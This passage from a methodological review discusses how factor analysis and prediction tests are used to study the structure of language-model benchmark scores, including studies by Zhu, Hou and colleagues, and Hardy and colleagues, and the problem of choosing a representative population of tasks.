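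With two methods based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data into groups, the three factors instead increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. Both methods also predicted worse than ridge regression when they used only the average. This makes the linear results more credible, since 96 configurations is little data for learning a roughly straight-line relationship from splits. But the advantage of using several factors still depends on the prediction method.

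Zhu attributes the disagreement between the structural and predictive tests to their different standards. Parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it explains a lot of variance, whereas a small improvement in prediction can be statistically clear. Zhu recommends that benchmark builders report both tests.

Another possible explanation is that a plain average is not the best single index. Suppose one ability determines every result, and four benchmarks load 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.5 on it. Their plain average predicts 67% of the variance in a fifth benchmark that loads 0.9. A weighted average that relies mainly on the two better measures predicts 77%. A regression on three factors can fit such weights, so the factors can predict better than a plain average even when there is only one ability.

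Zhu tried predicting from the first factor alone, but it predicted only 11% of the variance. A well-estimated general factor should predict about as well as the average, so the poor result probably reflects how the factor was estimated. A fairer comparison would fit a one-factor model from the start. Hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would also help, because each prediction in the study could draw on the other three.

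Hou and colleagues tested whether the categories of human psychology apply to language models. They had sorted their 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning. They left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on a task from the main component of the other 12 tasks. They then checked whether adding the family's scores on other tasks in the same group improved the prediction, and compared this improvement with that from all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes. The psychological groups had no reliable advantage over random ones. With only two or three tasks per group and 23 families, a modest advantage would have been hard to detect.

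### When nobody agrees on the population

The main objection to this procedure, as with hand-picked stimuli, is that there is no agreed population of tasks or minds to sample from. Hardy and colleagues drew questions at random, but from six benchmarks that the leaderboard's operators had picked. Drawing 400 or even 4,000 samples gives a more precise answer about those benchmarks but doesn't make them more representative.

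Researchers can respond by covering a stated domain systematically. In a study of perceived minds, they could list kinds of entity (humans, other animals, machines, organizations and gods) and kinds of capacity (bodily, emotional, perceptual, cognitive, moral and social), then include several examples of each. Critics can still object to the list, but they can name what is missing, add it and refit the factors. A study is harder to correct if researchers included whatever came to mind, such as a single robot.

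Systematic coverage doesn't settle how much weight each kind should get, but sometimes the weights don't matter. In the earlier example with two generations of models, changing the mix changed the correlation between two tests across the whole table, but the correlation within each generation was always 0. Researchers who disagree about the right mix can still agree that the tests are related across generations and unrelated within them. Reporting results for several plausible mixes shows which conclusions depend on the mix.

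The other reply is to make narrower claims. Zhu applies the results only to the advanced models that had been tested on the economic benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues say that their variance shares depend on the leaderboard and that its models are not representative of all language models. Such claims are easier to defend but less useful to someone choosing a model for a task that no leaderboard covers. Later studies can also test them directly, for instance by checking whether Zhu's single factor reappears among models released after July 2026.
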